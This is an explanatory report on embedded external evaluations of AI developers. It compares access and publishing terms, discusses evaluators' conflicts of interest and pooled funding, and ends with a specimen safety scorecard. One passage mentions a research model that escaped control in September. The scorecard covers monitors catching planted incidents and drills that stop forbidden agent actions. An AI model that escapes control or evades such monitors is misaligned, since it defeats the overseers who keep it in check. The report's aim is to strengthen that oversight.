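OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements. The details come from EconoTimes, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

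| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
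| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what belongs there | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Further limits on publishing | No veto over findings | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from staff conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
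| Right to describe the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR works at both companies, so the difference in access is easier to see. Its first assessment at OpenAI covers one reinforcement learning run, the company's largest so far, though METR can set its own priorities within that run.

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, but not Altman's stronger promise. He still welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

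The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. The model that escaped in September was a research model, so if Transluce found a similar problem in December, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report, but not the public. That is a real safeguard if the committee acts, but the public would have no way to know whether it had.

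The rule on staff conversations is easier to defend, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would itself alert readers.

OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its summary. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, subject to the two restrictions in the table, and will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

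Anthropic gives wider access but has power over redactions, and it redacted key evidence from METR's report on the speed of AI research. METR then published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are but still have to take METR's word for what fills them, so the report's credibility depends partly on METR's independence.

### Conflicts of interest

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for that assessment, though it used free computing tokens. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

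Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest that aren't financial. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

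The point about staffing has some merit, since Bot Mutiny puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR has been more independent than Gyges's argument would predict, and has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. But he is right about authority. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but it can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

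Some people also distrust evaluators because they think evaluators exaggerate the danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophes, and some of Anthropic's early investors came from it. Such ties could make an evaluator too harsh on AI in general or too kind to Anthropic.

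A large professional firm would have fewer of these ties but more commercial ones. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting company Accenture would also work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying Accenture, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

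Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose it. The larger conflict of interest is that Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt that business too.

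Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker public check than an evaluator that writes mainly for outsiders.

Under pooled funding, every developer would pay into a common fund, which would choose the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report could not then cut the evaluator's budget. American accounting offers a model, since listed companies pay a levy to fund the board that inspects their auditors. The law also requires a lead audit partner to step down after five years and restricts companies from hiring their recent auditors into top finance jobs. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for its own proposal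 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### A specimen scorecard

The scorecard below keeps its measures separate and sets invented minimum standards for two of them. A company fails if it takes more than ten minutes to stop a forbidden action in a drill, or if its monitors catch fewer than 90% of planted incidents.

Some measures work better in pairs, such as the number of incidents a company reports and the number of planted incidents its monitors catch. A company can report fewer incidents by searching less carefully, but it will then catch fewer of the planted ones. Assessors should also record the software around each model, because it made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

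| Measure | Definition | Source | Checker | Likely way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Last quarter's sales, after deducting partners' share | Company accounts | Financial auditor | Bringing sales forward with temporary discounts |
| Customer retention | Share of last year's customers still paying, with and without the largest | Billing records | Financial auditor | Locking customers into long contracts |
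| Usefulness | Share of finished tasks that experts accept without knowing who did them | Private set of real tasks | Independent testing company | Training on similar tasks, or using special software for the test |
| Time to stop | Minutes from the first forbidden action to the end of the run | Logs of unannounced drills | Embedded evaluator | Warning staff that a drill is coming |
| Detection | Share of planted incidents that monitors catch | Monitoring logs | Embedded evaluator | Learning to recognise the planted incidents |
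| Incidents | Serious unauthorised actions per million hours of agent use | Incident records and usage logs | Embedded evaluator | Calling serious incidents minor, or adding hours of trivial use |
| Safety claims | Share of claims, published in advance, that survive an attempt to disprove them | The company's safety case | Evaluators paid from a pooled fund | Making claims too vague or too modest to fail |
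| Mission result | Change in a named outcome, compared with a similar group that didn't get the product | Trial with a published plan | University researchers | Running trials only where success is likely |
| Openness to evaluators | Share of access requests granted, and of findings that redactions affected | Evaluators' own records | A second evaluator | Choosing evaluators who ask for little |
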